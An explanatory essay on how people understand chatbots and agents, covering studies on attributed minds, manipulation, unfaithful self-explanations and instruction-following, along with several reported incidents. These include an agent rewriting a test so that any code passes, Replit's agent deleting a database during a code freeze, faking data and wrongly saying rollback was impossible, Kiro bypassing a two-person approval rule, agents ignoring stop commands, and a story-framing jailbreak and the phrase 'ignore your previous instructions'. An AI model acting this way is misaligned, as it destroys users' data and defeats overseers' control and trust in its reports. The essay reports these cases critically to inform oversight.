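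Besides consciousness, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants about 20 specific mental states, which fell into two groups, intelligence and experience. Participants' ratings of ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence, which included knowing, planning and deciding, and 12 for experience, which included fear, guilt and happiness. Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly took its advice more often, but those who thought it more conscious did not.

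This split matters for fault-finding because lying seems to require knowledge and planning, but most people do not think it requires feelings. A person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that ChatGPT feels nothing and that it lied to them. In a University of Waterloo statement, Colombatto listed planning, acting intentionally and self-control among the abilities that moral responsibility depends on. People already credit ChatGPT with a good deal of planning ability.

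The way a chatbot writes also affects these judgments. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) cites an earlier survey which found that people judge consciousness more by self-reflection and emotional expression than by apparent knowledge, though the same cue sometimes raised one person's rating and lowered another's. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that phrases such as "I might be wrong" tend to make a chatbot seem more conscious, which is awkward because they are also useful warnings to check the answer.

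A chatbot's human-like cues may take a while to appear. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. They looked for 14 human-like behaviours, including empathy and claims to have a body, and most of these usually first appeared after the opening reply. In a separate experiment with 1,101 people, those who talked to a version of a chatbot with many such behaviours saw it as more human-like than those who talked to a plainer version. So someone who starts a conversation thinking of the chatbot as a tool may think of it differently by the end.

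### Manipulation and deception

In May 2026, 22% of 1,163 US chatbot users said they had felt manipulated while using a chatbot (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The figure does not show whether they felt manipulated by the chatbot, the company behind it, or someone else, such as an advertiser.

For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 regular LLM users aged 18 to 29, many of them students of computing or design. Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same question. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

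Participants were good at spotting some manipulative tactics. Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with a list of products to buy, and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. But only 17 thought excessive flattery was manipulative, since many expect a chatbot to be nice. People would probably notice less in everyday use, where no interviewer asks them about manipulation.

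Some participants explained the manipulative replies as attempts to persuade them. Others insisted that the system was only predicting text. A third group agreed that it had no inner states but still described its replies as if it cared, wanted something or was disappointed. Shi and colleagues describe these accounts as hybrids, in which people apply human-like reasoning to a system they know is statistical. The paper does not give the size of each group.

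The interviews cannot establish how literally participants meant what they said about the chatbot's intentions. Someone who says that a chess computer is after the queen usually knows that it is running a program. The participants may likewise have been using the intentional stance, describing the chatbot as if it had intentions without believing that it had any.

The interviewers also asked who was responsible. For the false counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the language model and 2 the user. For a reply with made-up academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. In the flattery scenario, 6 blamed the user. Perhaps people blame the company when a reply looks like a decision somebody made, and the model when it looks like a malfunction.

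In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive replies. The most common complaint was oversimplification (54%), while 40% reported factual errors and 16% reported made-up stories. Half held the designers responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% the users.

Zhan and colleagues then interviewed 12 of these people in early 2024. Nine said ChatGPT did not deceive intentionally, because it had no consciousness. A robotics engineer said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." A chef saw nothing wrong with the machine and blamed her difficulties on her own lack of knowledge.

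The interviewees had also tried to correct ChatGPT. Some told it that it was wrong, while others gave it examples or pasted in the error message from code that had failed. Five saw no improvement, and the four who saw some had all given it explicit instructions. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the design explanation, according to which criticizing the chatbot helps little unless the criticism adds useful information to the context.

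### Who gets blamed and what gets flagged

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to sleep better. It recommends one brand of magnesium tablets and cites a study that does not exist. The reply has two faults, and how he explains the reply affects which one he pursues.

| His explanation | Whom he blames | What he is likely to flag | What he is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lied to me | The chatbot | The invented study | Whether other people get the same brand |
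| It was built to sell | The company | The brand recommendation | Invented studies in replies with nothing to sell |
| It doesn't know any better | The developers, or nobody | Perhaps nothing, since he expects mistakes | A mistake that keeps recurring |
| I asked badly | Himself | Nothing | Both faults |

He could also test each explanation. If the chatbot lied, it knew the truth, so pressing it might bring out a real study. One of Shi's participants had tried something similar with links that did not match the text. She said that when users ask ChatGPT which article it meant, "it will name a wrong one". That is easier to explain if the model produces a plausible reference when it has no real one to give.

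If someone built the chatbot to sell this brand, the brand should come up for other people and in new chats. If the chatbot names a different brand each time, random sampling is the more likely explanation. Even a consistent answer doesn't prove a commercial deal, because the training text may mention the brand often, or another company may have planted it in the man's stored memory through a "Summarize with AI" button.

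Of the explanations users give for a bad answer, blaming themselves is the most useful for getting a better one but the least useful to other people, because users reword the question instead of reporting the fault. Sometimes the question was vague. Users who believe the product was built to sell at least direct their complaints to an organisation that can change it. Shi and colleagues argue that companies should be held responsible and cannot excuse themselves by saying that the AI did it.

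The link between blame and reporting is partly guesswork, however, because Shi and colleagues asked about hypothetical cases, Zhan and colleagues asked about remembered ones, and neither followed people to see what they reported. One of Zhan's interviewees, a civil servant, held ChatGPT itself responsible because he was dealing directly with it, and he was the only interviewee who never tried to correct it. We would expect this from the table if someone sees no human to complain to, but it is a single case.

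### Asking a chatbot why it made a mistake

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, it is natural to ask it why. Asking a human adviser often helps because people can remember some of what they were thinking, although they also misreport their reasons. It is much less clear what a chatbot's explanation is evidence of.

When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an earlier answer, it generates a likely continuation of the conversation, as it does for any other question. The product does not normally keep a record of why the earlier answer came out as it did. The model does process that answer again, or reuses calculations saved from the first time, and this may give it some access to what produced the answer. But it can explain just as fluently an answer that a different model wrote and the user pasted in.

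The question's wording also affects the explanation. If the man asks "Did you recommend that brand because they pay you?", the chatbot may say yes because of the same tendency to agree that led it to praise the business plan. A neutral question is better, but the chatbot can still give him a different reason each time he asks because its answers are sampled.

A chatbot's statements about its own behavior deserve different weight depending on their subject. A chatbot can quote an earlier message or a search result from its context, and the user can check the quotation. It cannot observe a filter that acts after the model has finished writing, unless the surrounding software passes that information to it. Its general statements about how it works may come from training text about older systems. Statements about its own internal calculations are the hardest to check, and researchers have had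 to develop special methods to test them.

One such method traces the calculations directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model had not used it.

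Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence of why a model gave its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because it can affect the answer, but it may leave things out. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

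Another approach is to test whether a model's answers about itself contain information that an outsider would not have. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared 21 models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The answers were often accurate, but they seemed to rest on general knowledge that both models shared.

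Some evidence also suggests that language models have real but patchy self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's calculations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing.

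In a further test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for that word into the model's earlier calculations, it more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The answer depended partly on the model's internal state, but the model made up the reason, since Lindsey had put the word there. The most capable models did best in these experiments, so later ones may well do better. Users still cannot tell a reply based on self-knowledge from one that merely sounds plausible.

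A chatbot's statements about its inner life raise the same problem. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and released conversations in which it claimed to be aware of its existence and to feel happy or sad at times. Few if any experts agreed. Human writing is full of such claims, so a model trained on it could produce them whether or not they were true. A denial would also prove little, because a company can train a model to deny having feelings.

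A chatbot's explanation of its mistake can still suggest what to check. The researchers found out what influenced a model by changing something and observing the effect, and users can do a rough version of this. If the chatbot says it chose the magnesium brand because the man had mentioned it earlier, he can ask several times in new chats without mentioning the brand. If the chatbot keeps naming it, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

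The original question and answer are better evidence for a complaint than the chatbot's later admission that it lied. Somebody who reads only the admission may blame a motive that the user's follow-up question suggested. Posts that quote such admissions can also be counted as cases of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

### When talk of goals is useful

Philosophers disagree about whether everyday descriptions of language models in mental terms are ever warranted. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, distinguish inflationists, who think at least some of these descriptions are warranted, from deflationists, who think none are. Users can learn from both sides without settling the dispute.

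Describing AI systems in terms of goals is most useful for agents, which are systems that carry out longer tasks by using tools. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails an automatic test. The agent tries several repairs, and when none of them works, it rewrites the test so that any program would pass. A programmer who thought of the agent as trying to get the test to pass would have been prepared for this, and for other routes the agent has not yet taken, such as deleting the test or writing code that recognises it and returns the expected answer. The agent does produce text only by predicting the next token, but knowing this would not have helped the programmer foresee any of these actions.

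The programmer can also check whether it is accurate to describe the agent as having a goal. If they lock the test file and the agent finds another way to get the same result, it is behaving as something with that goal would. If it goes back to ordinary repairs, rewriting the test may have been a one-off. Refusing to describe agents in terms of goals can therefore make people less alert. Shi and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they suggest that users who deny chatbots any mental states may resist persuasion but overlook subtle manipulation.

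Several goals can fit the same behaviour. People might say that an agent that rewrote a test wanted the test to pass, to finish quickly or to please the programmer. These descriptions predict different behaviour when, for example, passing the test would take all night. One incident is rarely enough to choose between them, and people may pick the motive a human colleague would have had.

The intentional stance also assumes a fairly consistent agent. A chess computer plays to win every game, whereas a chatbot may behave differently after a small change in wording or because of random sampling. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) considers the view that chatbots are engaged in a kind of role play. If hidden instructions tell a chatbot to play a greedy pirate, a user can predict its replies very well by assuming it is greedy, until someone changes the instructions. A user who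 thinks the language model itself is greedy will wrongly expect greed from every other product built on it.

People who attribute a goal to an agent may also assume that it has feelings. A programmer whose coding agent rewrote a test to make it pass may think that the agent cheated and knew it was wrong, and may feel reassured when it apologises and promises not to do it again. The rewritten test is not evidence of guilt, and the promise may have no effect once it drops out of the context. The programmer still has to find out whether the behaviour came from the model's training, the harness, or an instruction to get the test passing by any means, because each needs a different repair.

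## Beliefs about obedience to instructions and rules

A programmer who tells an agent to leave a test file alone expects it to obey, because computers usually do what people tell them. Someone who expects a chatbot to obey may believe that it will carry out any clear instruction, that it cannot break its developer's rules because they work like program code, or that it refuses only what it is unable to do. None of these beliefs is true in general, though each is true of some part of the product.

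### What an instruction does

A conventional program either executes a command as written or stops with an error. A language model receives an instruction as part of the text in its context, and the instruction makes some replies more likely and others less likely. Companies train their models to follow instructions, so the effect is usually large. Someone who asks for an answer in French will almost always get one, but nothing in the process guarantees it.

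A small chance of breaking an instruction matters little in a single reply but a great deal when an agent works through a long task. Suppose a programmer tells an agent never to edit a certain file, and the agent has a 1% chance of editing it at each step. If the steps are independent, a task of 200 steps has an 87% chance of at least one forbidden edit. Firmer wording that cut the risk to 0.1% per step would still leave an 18% chance. The numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but they show how an agent can follow an instruction for many steps and then break it. If the programmer instead removed the agent's permission to write to the file, the risk would not grow with the number of steps.

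Instructions also fail for reasons other than chance. "Don't change anything" conflicts with "fix the login page", and the agent will act on one of them. In a long session, an instruction may drop out of the context. A web page that the agent reads may also contain instructions planted by a stranger.

Even perfect obedience would not always prevent unwanted actions, because people leave things out of their instructions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card, though he had neither requested nor ruled out a purchase.

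### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version required models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into a category that called for refusal or extra caution. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 and put "faithfulness to human intent" at its foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address.

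The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version of the Model Spec similar in substance to the old one, but welcomes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of a request. A model should ask when a request is unclear, and speak up when the person might regret it. In OpenAI's example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user may be sorry later, but it should not treat its guess about the user's second thoughts as the user's decision.

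The Spec also ranks the people who give instructions, in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

Suppose a furniture shop builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and instructs it to discuss only furniture. A customer asks for help with a tax return, the chatbot politely declines, and the customer types "ignore your previous instructions". The chatbot should decline again, because the shop's instruction outranks the customer's. The customer can't see the shop's instruction, only that the chatbot disobeyed a clear one. If the customer reports this as a fault, they are reporting a chatbot that works as the shop intended.

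Some rules in the Spec are easier to override than others. Instructions at the highest level, which OpenAI calls root, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can be enough to override guidelines, which are even weaker. In October OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. Side effects include files an agent deletes during a task, so this principle is among the most important to people who use agents. Mowshowitz regrets the change but says it may make little practical difference.

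### Rules as program code

A company trains a language model to follow a document like the Model Spec, rather than installing the document as it would a program, and the resulting model mostly behaves as the document describes. OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not yet fully meet the October version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines such documents as descriptions of how models "are intended to behave".

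Someone who thinks that a chatbot's rules are code will find a violation hard to explain, and may suppose that a hacker was involved or that the screenshot is fake. But this mistaken belief helps oversight, because people who hold it will treat every breach of a published rule as a malfunction and may well report it. They will often be right to do so, because such a breach counts as a flaw. Someone who regards the rules as mere aspirations may ignore the same breach.

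Other limits are program code. A filter can stop a reply after the model has written it, and the harness can block an action whatever text the model produces. OpenAI noted in the October 2025 version of the Spec that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk, and called the document one component of its safety strategy.

However, code enforces only what its settings cover. Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve any change to a live system. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

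### What a refusal shows

The furniture chatbot could have written about tax, but it refused because of the shop's instruction. A refusal can also come from training that made the model unlikely to comply, from a separate filter, or from a missing tool such as web search. Of these causes, only a missing tool means the product cannot do the task.

A chatbot's statement that it lacks an ability is also weak evidence. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. A user who stopped after the first reply would have wrongly believed that the product had no access to their location.

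People who mistake a chatbot's refusal for inability may stop testing too early. A parent who asks a chatbot how a 14-year-old could buy vapes, and gets a refusal, may conclude that it can't give such advice and tell other parents so. But the parent has only seen the chatbot refuse one wording once, and the child may still get the advice by asking for a story about a 14-year-old who buys vapes.

Users can often tell whether a chatbot is following a rule or lacks an ability by asking for the same skill in a harmless form. If a chatbot won't write a letter in a doctor's name but will write the same letter in the user's own name, it can write letters, and something is stopping it from impersonating the doctor. Asking again in a few new chats would show whether the refusal is consistent.

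### Why Johnny couldn't prompt

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of how non-experts instruct a language model, predates most of today's chatbots. Ten people without AI expertise used a tool to design a chatbot entirely through written instructions. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and was meant to talk someone through cooking a recipe. Participants chatted with it, looked for problems, and rewrote the instructions to fix them.

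They wrote to the model much as they would have written to a person. They gave it direct, polite instructions and were reluctant to repeat themselves or add sample dialogues, although both helped to steer GPT-3. A human assistant might find the repetition insulting and would not need the samples.

Participants also drew general conclusions from single trials. If a new instruction fixed a problem in one conversation, they tended to consider the problem solved, and if it didn't, they tended to decide that the model couldn't do what they wanted. The tool had features for testing instructions systematically, but participants tried things out as they occurred to them. Their tendency to infer inability from one failure resembles the belief that a refusal shows inability.

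The first of these findings is more dated than the second. Current models follow plain requests far better than GPT-3 did, so instructing a chatbot as if it were a person now works much of the time. The belief stayed the same but became more accurate because the models changed, just as the valve theory of thermostats becomes more accurate when a house gets a modulating furnace. But replies still vary, so one trial is a poor test.

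*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether beginning programming students fail to get working code from language models because they lack technical vocabulary or because they do not realise how much information the model needs. Poor vocabulary was merely correlated with failure, whereas the information in a prompt predicted success. Students also got stuck making trivial edits. This suggests a limit to treating a model like a person, because a tutor who has read the exercise can fill in a detail the student forgot, while a model that has only the student's prompt has to guess.

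Kuo, Liu and colleagues built a tool that may help with the problem of people testing only once. Members of a group on the chat platform Discord use it to edit their bot's instructions together, and it generates concrete situations that show what a change would do. Neither project repeated the 2023 experiment with a current model, so it is uncertain how many people would still stop after one test.

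### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit and posting about it as he went. Replit's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language, which is known as vibe coding. On 17 July Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, except perhaps for some in his childhood.

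By the next day he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and false reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). So he already had evidence that the agent did not reliably do what he wanted.

Lemkin had given the agent strict orders. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a text file in the project, replit.md, contained instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on code and actions. He later said that he had given one order eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's own account links that order to the freeze, while The Register links it to a separate episode in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

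During the freeze, the agent wiped the app's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent explained that the database had appeared empty and that it had then run the command "npm run db:push". In projects of this kind, that command usually changes a database's structure to match the code, and it can destroy data. The command reached the real records because Replit used one database for both testing and the live app.

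Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. It said it had, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* also quotes it as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking". When asked, it rated the damage at 95 out of 100. It also told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier saved version because it had destroyed every version.

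The data really was deleted, but the rollback worked, and Lemkin announced on 19 July that he had his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The statement about panic deserves no more weight than any other chatbot's account of its own mistake.

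It is still unclear why the order failed. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check whether the freeze was still in the agent's context or whether a later request conflicted with it. On 20 July he tried another freeze. He posted that such tools had no way to enforce one, and within seconds the agent broke the freeze.

Lemkin had spent a day complaining that the agent didn't always obey him, but he seems to have thought it would obey an emphatic enough order. He asked on X how anyone could use such a tool for live systems "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". He relied on an order where he needed protections that work whatever the agent does. Some of these were available to him, but Replit did not yet offer others.

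| Safeguard | What it would have changed | Could Lemkin have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the records outside Replit | He could have restored them whatever the agent did | Yes |
| Made-up records until the app was finished | The agent would have had nothing valuable to delete | Yes, though the app would have been less useful |
| Reading the guide to rollbacks | He would have had reason to doubt that recovery was impossible | Yes |
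| Separate databases for testing and live use | The command would have hit the test data | Not as a standard Replit feature |
| A mode in which the agent can only talk | He could have discussed the app during the freeze without risk | No, Replit added it later |

Lemkin plausibly skipped the first two because he believed the agent would obey the freeze, which would have made them unnecessary. That belief does not explain the shared database. SaaStr says the team never imagined that Replit would use a single database, which was a mistake about the harness. Nor does belief in obedience explain why Lemkin accepted that a rollback was impossible. He believed the agent when it said so, and SaaStr says this nearly prevented the recovery.

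Less was at risk than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2025) described a live company database, but The Stack wrote that "production" was a rather grand word for a project Lemkin had put together quickly to try out Replit.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and within days the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. It later introduced a plan mode, in which the agent can discuss ideas and draw up task lists but cannot alter the code or data (Sawers, 2025). SaaStr objected that a planning mode still would not be a true code freeze. Lemkin predicted the agent's behavior poorly when he expected a freeze to hold, but it was reasonable to demand this of the product. His public complaints preceded several of the changes he needed.

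### When an order is enough

For most everyday requests, believing that the chatbot will obey does no harm. Someone who asks for a summary of under 100 words and gets 140 can see the failure and ask again. The belief even encourages the good habit of stating clearly what one wants.

Instructions become less dependable as an agent does more between its user's checks. One person asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a live database and its backups, which the agent could also access. The deletion took roughly nine seconds, too little time for anyone to type an objection.

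An AI agent can fail to follow a command to stop, just as it can fail to follow any other instruction. When an agent built with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, began deleting a user's Gmail messages in bulk, repeated stop commands did not halt it. Shutting down the program an agent runs in, or withdrawing its access to the account, is a more reliable way to stop it.

Requiring approval for each action is safer if the harness enforces it. Lemkin's file included an instruction to show him every change first, but the agent could skip that step. It cannot do so if the harness holds back each command until the user clicks a button. The user may still approve commands carelessly. Wang and colleagues note from earlier research that people who have to check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny. An approval button is therefore most useful when it appears rarely,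 for actions such as deletions and payments rather than minor edits.

A record of obedience is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. An agent that breaks one order in a hundred has a 37% chance of obeying a hundred in a row, and by then its user may have stopped backing up data. Most of those orders were probably about small things, so they are weak evidence of what the agent will do when an order to leave the data alone conflicts with finishing its task.

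## How beliefs decide where people look for faults

Nobody can try everything on a chatbot, so testers have to choose what to try, and their beliefs about how it works affect that choice. One tester's choice matters little, but when many testers make the same choice, they are almost certain to find some faults and may never find others. A formula from research on software design shows how large this effect can be.

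### The chance that somebody finds a fault

Suppose that one tester has a probability p of finding a certain fault, and so a probability 1 − p of missing it. If n testers work independently with the same chance, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for every fault in the system gives the number of different faults the group can expect to find:

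expected faults found = Σⱼ [1 − (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ]

Here pⱼ is one tester's chance of finding fault j. Dividing the result by the total number of faults gives the group's coverage.

The formula goes back to work on usability problems, which are features that make a program hard to use. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) covers 11 studies in which users tried out a program or specialists inspected it. The number of problems found rose with the number of people much as it would if each person's test were an independent random draw. Nielsen and Landauer wanted to help companies decide how much testing to pay for.

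Their version uses a single average chance, L, for all N problems, so the expected number found by n users is N(1 − (1 − L)ⁿ). According to the usability research firm MeasuringU, Nielsen gave 0.31 as a typical value of L. At that rate, five users would find 84% of the problems. Less obvious problems take more users to find. MeasuringU's example is the "butterfly ballot", a confusing ballot paper from the 2000 US presidential election. If it confuses one voter in ten, a test needs 22 people for a 90% chance that at least one of them is confused by it.

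People who test a chatbot often choose their own tasks, so their chance of finding a fault depends partly on what they believe about the chatbot. In a usability test, the organisers usually set the tasks.

### A hundred testers with one theory

Suppose 100 people test a chatbot, and all of them believe it looks up its answers in a database. They ask it about subjects they know well and check the answers. The chatbot has two faults. It sometimes invents books, and each tester has a 5% chance of catching this. It also sometimes uses a saved memory in a chat where the user has switched memory off. None of the testers looks for the second fault, because a database of facts would contain nothing about the testers themselves.

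The group has a 0.994 probability of finding X and zero probability of finding Y. Doubling the group would raise its probability of finding X to more than 0.999, but it would still never find Y.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 instead believe that the chatbot learns from every conversation and repeats what it hears to strangers. This belief is false, but it leads them to run the one test that can expose the broken setting. They type in an invented secret, open a new chat with memory switched off so that they look like a stranger, and try to get the chatbot to reveal the secret. Each of them has a 5% chance of finding Y and no chance of finding X.

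If A testers who share one theory of the model each have a chance aⱼ of finding fault j, and B testers with another theory each have a chance bⱼ, the chance that at least one tester finds it is 1 − (1 − aⱼ)ᴬ(1 − bⱼ)ᴮ. With 80 testers who believe the model is a database and 20 who try to get it to reveal secrets, that chance is 0.983 for fault X and 0.64 for fault Y.

| Group | Chance of finding X | Chance of finding Y | Expected faults found |
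|---|---|---|---|
| 100 database believers | 0.994 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 200 database believers | over 0.999 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80 database believers, 20 fishing for secrets | 0.983 | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| 50 of each | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| 100 people who each spend a fifth of their time fishing for secrets | 0.983 | 0.63 | 1.62 |

Sending 20 people to look elsewhere lowers the chance of finding X by about one percentage point, so little would be lost even if their theory led nowhere. A small group gains much less from splitting up. Five database believers would find 0.23 faults on average, and moving one of them to the other test raises this only to 0.24. A second theory helps most when so many people are already looking for the same fault that one more makes little difference.

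The last row assumes that a tester's chance of finding a fault is proportional to the time spent looking for it. On that assumption, an organiser could get nearly the same result without relying on disagreement between testers, by telling everyone to spend some time on the other test.

### When the formula misleads

The result for Y depends heavily on the assumption that database believers have no chance of finding it. If each had even a 0.5% chance, perhaps by noticing an oddly personal remark, there would be a 39% chance that at least one in a group of 100 would find it. People do find faults by accident, so a shared theory will seldom hide one completely.

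Testers also copy each other. Suppose the 100 database believers split into ten teams, and everyone in a team repeats one member's test and gets the same result. That leaves only ten independent attempts, so the chance of finding X falls from 0.994 to 0.40.

Using one average chance of detection for all faults causes a different error. Schmettow analysed several data sets from the usability literature and found that chances of detection were unequal in most of them, and that ignoring this biases the predictions. Suppose that half of a program's problems are obvious, with a 60% chance each, and half are obscure, with a 2% chance. The average is 31%, the typical value, but five users would find only 54% of the problems, not the 84% calculated from the average. Summing over separate faults avoids this error, but nobody knows the separate chances for a real chatbot.

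A group cannot tell from its own results what it has missed. Nielsen and Landauer proposed using early tests to estimate how many problems remain. If 100 testers all believed that a language model is a database, that estimate would be much too low. The later testers would mostly report X again, and an organiser who saw only repeats would conclude that little was left to find.

To find a fault, a tester also has to trigger it and then recognise it. A 5% chance of finding a fault might mean that 10% of testers trigger it and half of those recognise it. Beliefs can affect either step. The formula also gives trivial and dangerous faults equal weight, leaves out false alarms, and applies only if the company doesn't change the chatbot while people test it.

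### Everyday audits

People often find faults in a system while using it for something else. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) coined the term "everyday auditing" for when ordinary users notice harmful behaviour this way and try to understand or investigate it. They collected 15 cases and examined four closely. Apart from a few translation systems, all the cases involved older algorithms that sorted, labelled, cropped or rated things.

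In the best-known case, Colin Madland, a PhD student, was posting on Twitter in September 2020 about how the video-call program Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of his picture showed only Madland, who is white, and cropped out the colleague. He flipped the picture left to right, and the preview still showed him. Shen and colleagues point out that he was already thinking about racial bias, which may have helped him notice the cropping.

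Other users posted tall pictures with Barack Obama at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell at the other and a wide blank space between, so the preview could fit only one of them. It showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, so a user swapped it with Obama's blue one, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

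An engineering team leader told the testers that the cropping did not use facial recognition. Twitter later explained that the algorithm picked the part of a picture that people were most likely to look at. Anyone who thought it was recognising faces was therefore wrong, but the test with two faces still worked, because testers only had to compare the original pictures with the cropped ones. Shen and colleagues argue more generally that folk theories shape what users test, whether or not the theories are valid.

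The audit also shows how testers converge on the same test. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 17,984 tweets from this audit and three others, reports that users quickly copied the layout with two faces far apart. The copied tests gave strong evidence about racial bias, but few people used the layout to look for gender bias. In January 2019 a user had pointed out that the same algorithm had cut off the heads of two women in a picture and kept those of two men, but hardly anyone joined in to test this, then or when the subject came up again in 2020. Shen and colleagues could not say why, though they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to race.

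Two cases about online ratings show that people can test a system successfully without a good theory of how it works, and that a detailed theory doesn't guarantee success. In the first, guests on Booking.com noticed that when they gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything, the site showed a score of 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations of marks and could not get a lower score. Some thought the site was flattering poor hotels and others thought it had made a mistake, but they had found a real minimum whatever the reason for it. The company later lowered the minimum to 1.

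Business owners on the review site Yelp believed that it hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising, and they watched what happened to their reviews after calls from its sales staff. Other users thought that Yelp's filter removed reviews from accounts that looked fake, for example because they had no photograph and few friends. Under either theory, some good reviews would disappear. The business owners never proved theirs, and almost 700 lawsuits failed.

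A shared suspicion can also affect which evidence people offer. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained that Apple's credit card gave him a limit 20 times his wife's, and many others posted similar stories. Couples with equal limits had little reason to post. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination, although a journalist at TechCrunch argued that its methods fell well short of a modern audit.

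Professional testers can also all overlook the same fault. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. After release, users told the team that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

### Searching from experience

To study how people decide what to test, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 23 people to think aloud while they looked for harmful results in Google Images. The participants then kept a diary for two weeks, recording harmful behaviour in any system they used. They sent in 160 reports, 86 from deliberate searching and 74 from everyday use.

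Of the 23 participants, 17 drew their search ideas from their background, people they knew, or the media. One who studied computer science suggested searching for computer scientists, expecting to see men. Another, whose partner played video games, searched for "gamer". A third searched for a maid because of *The Help*, a film about Black maids.

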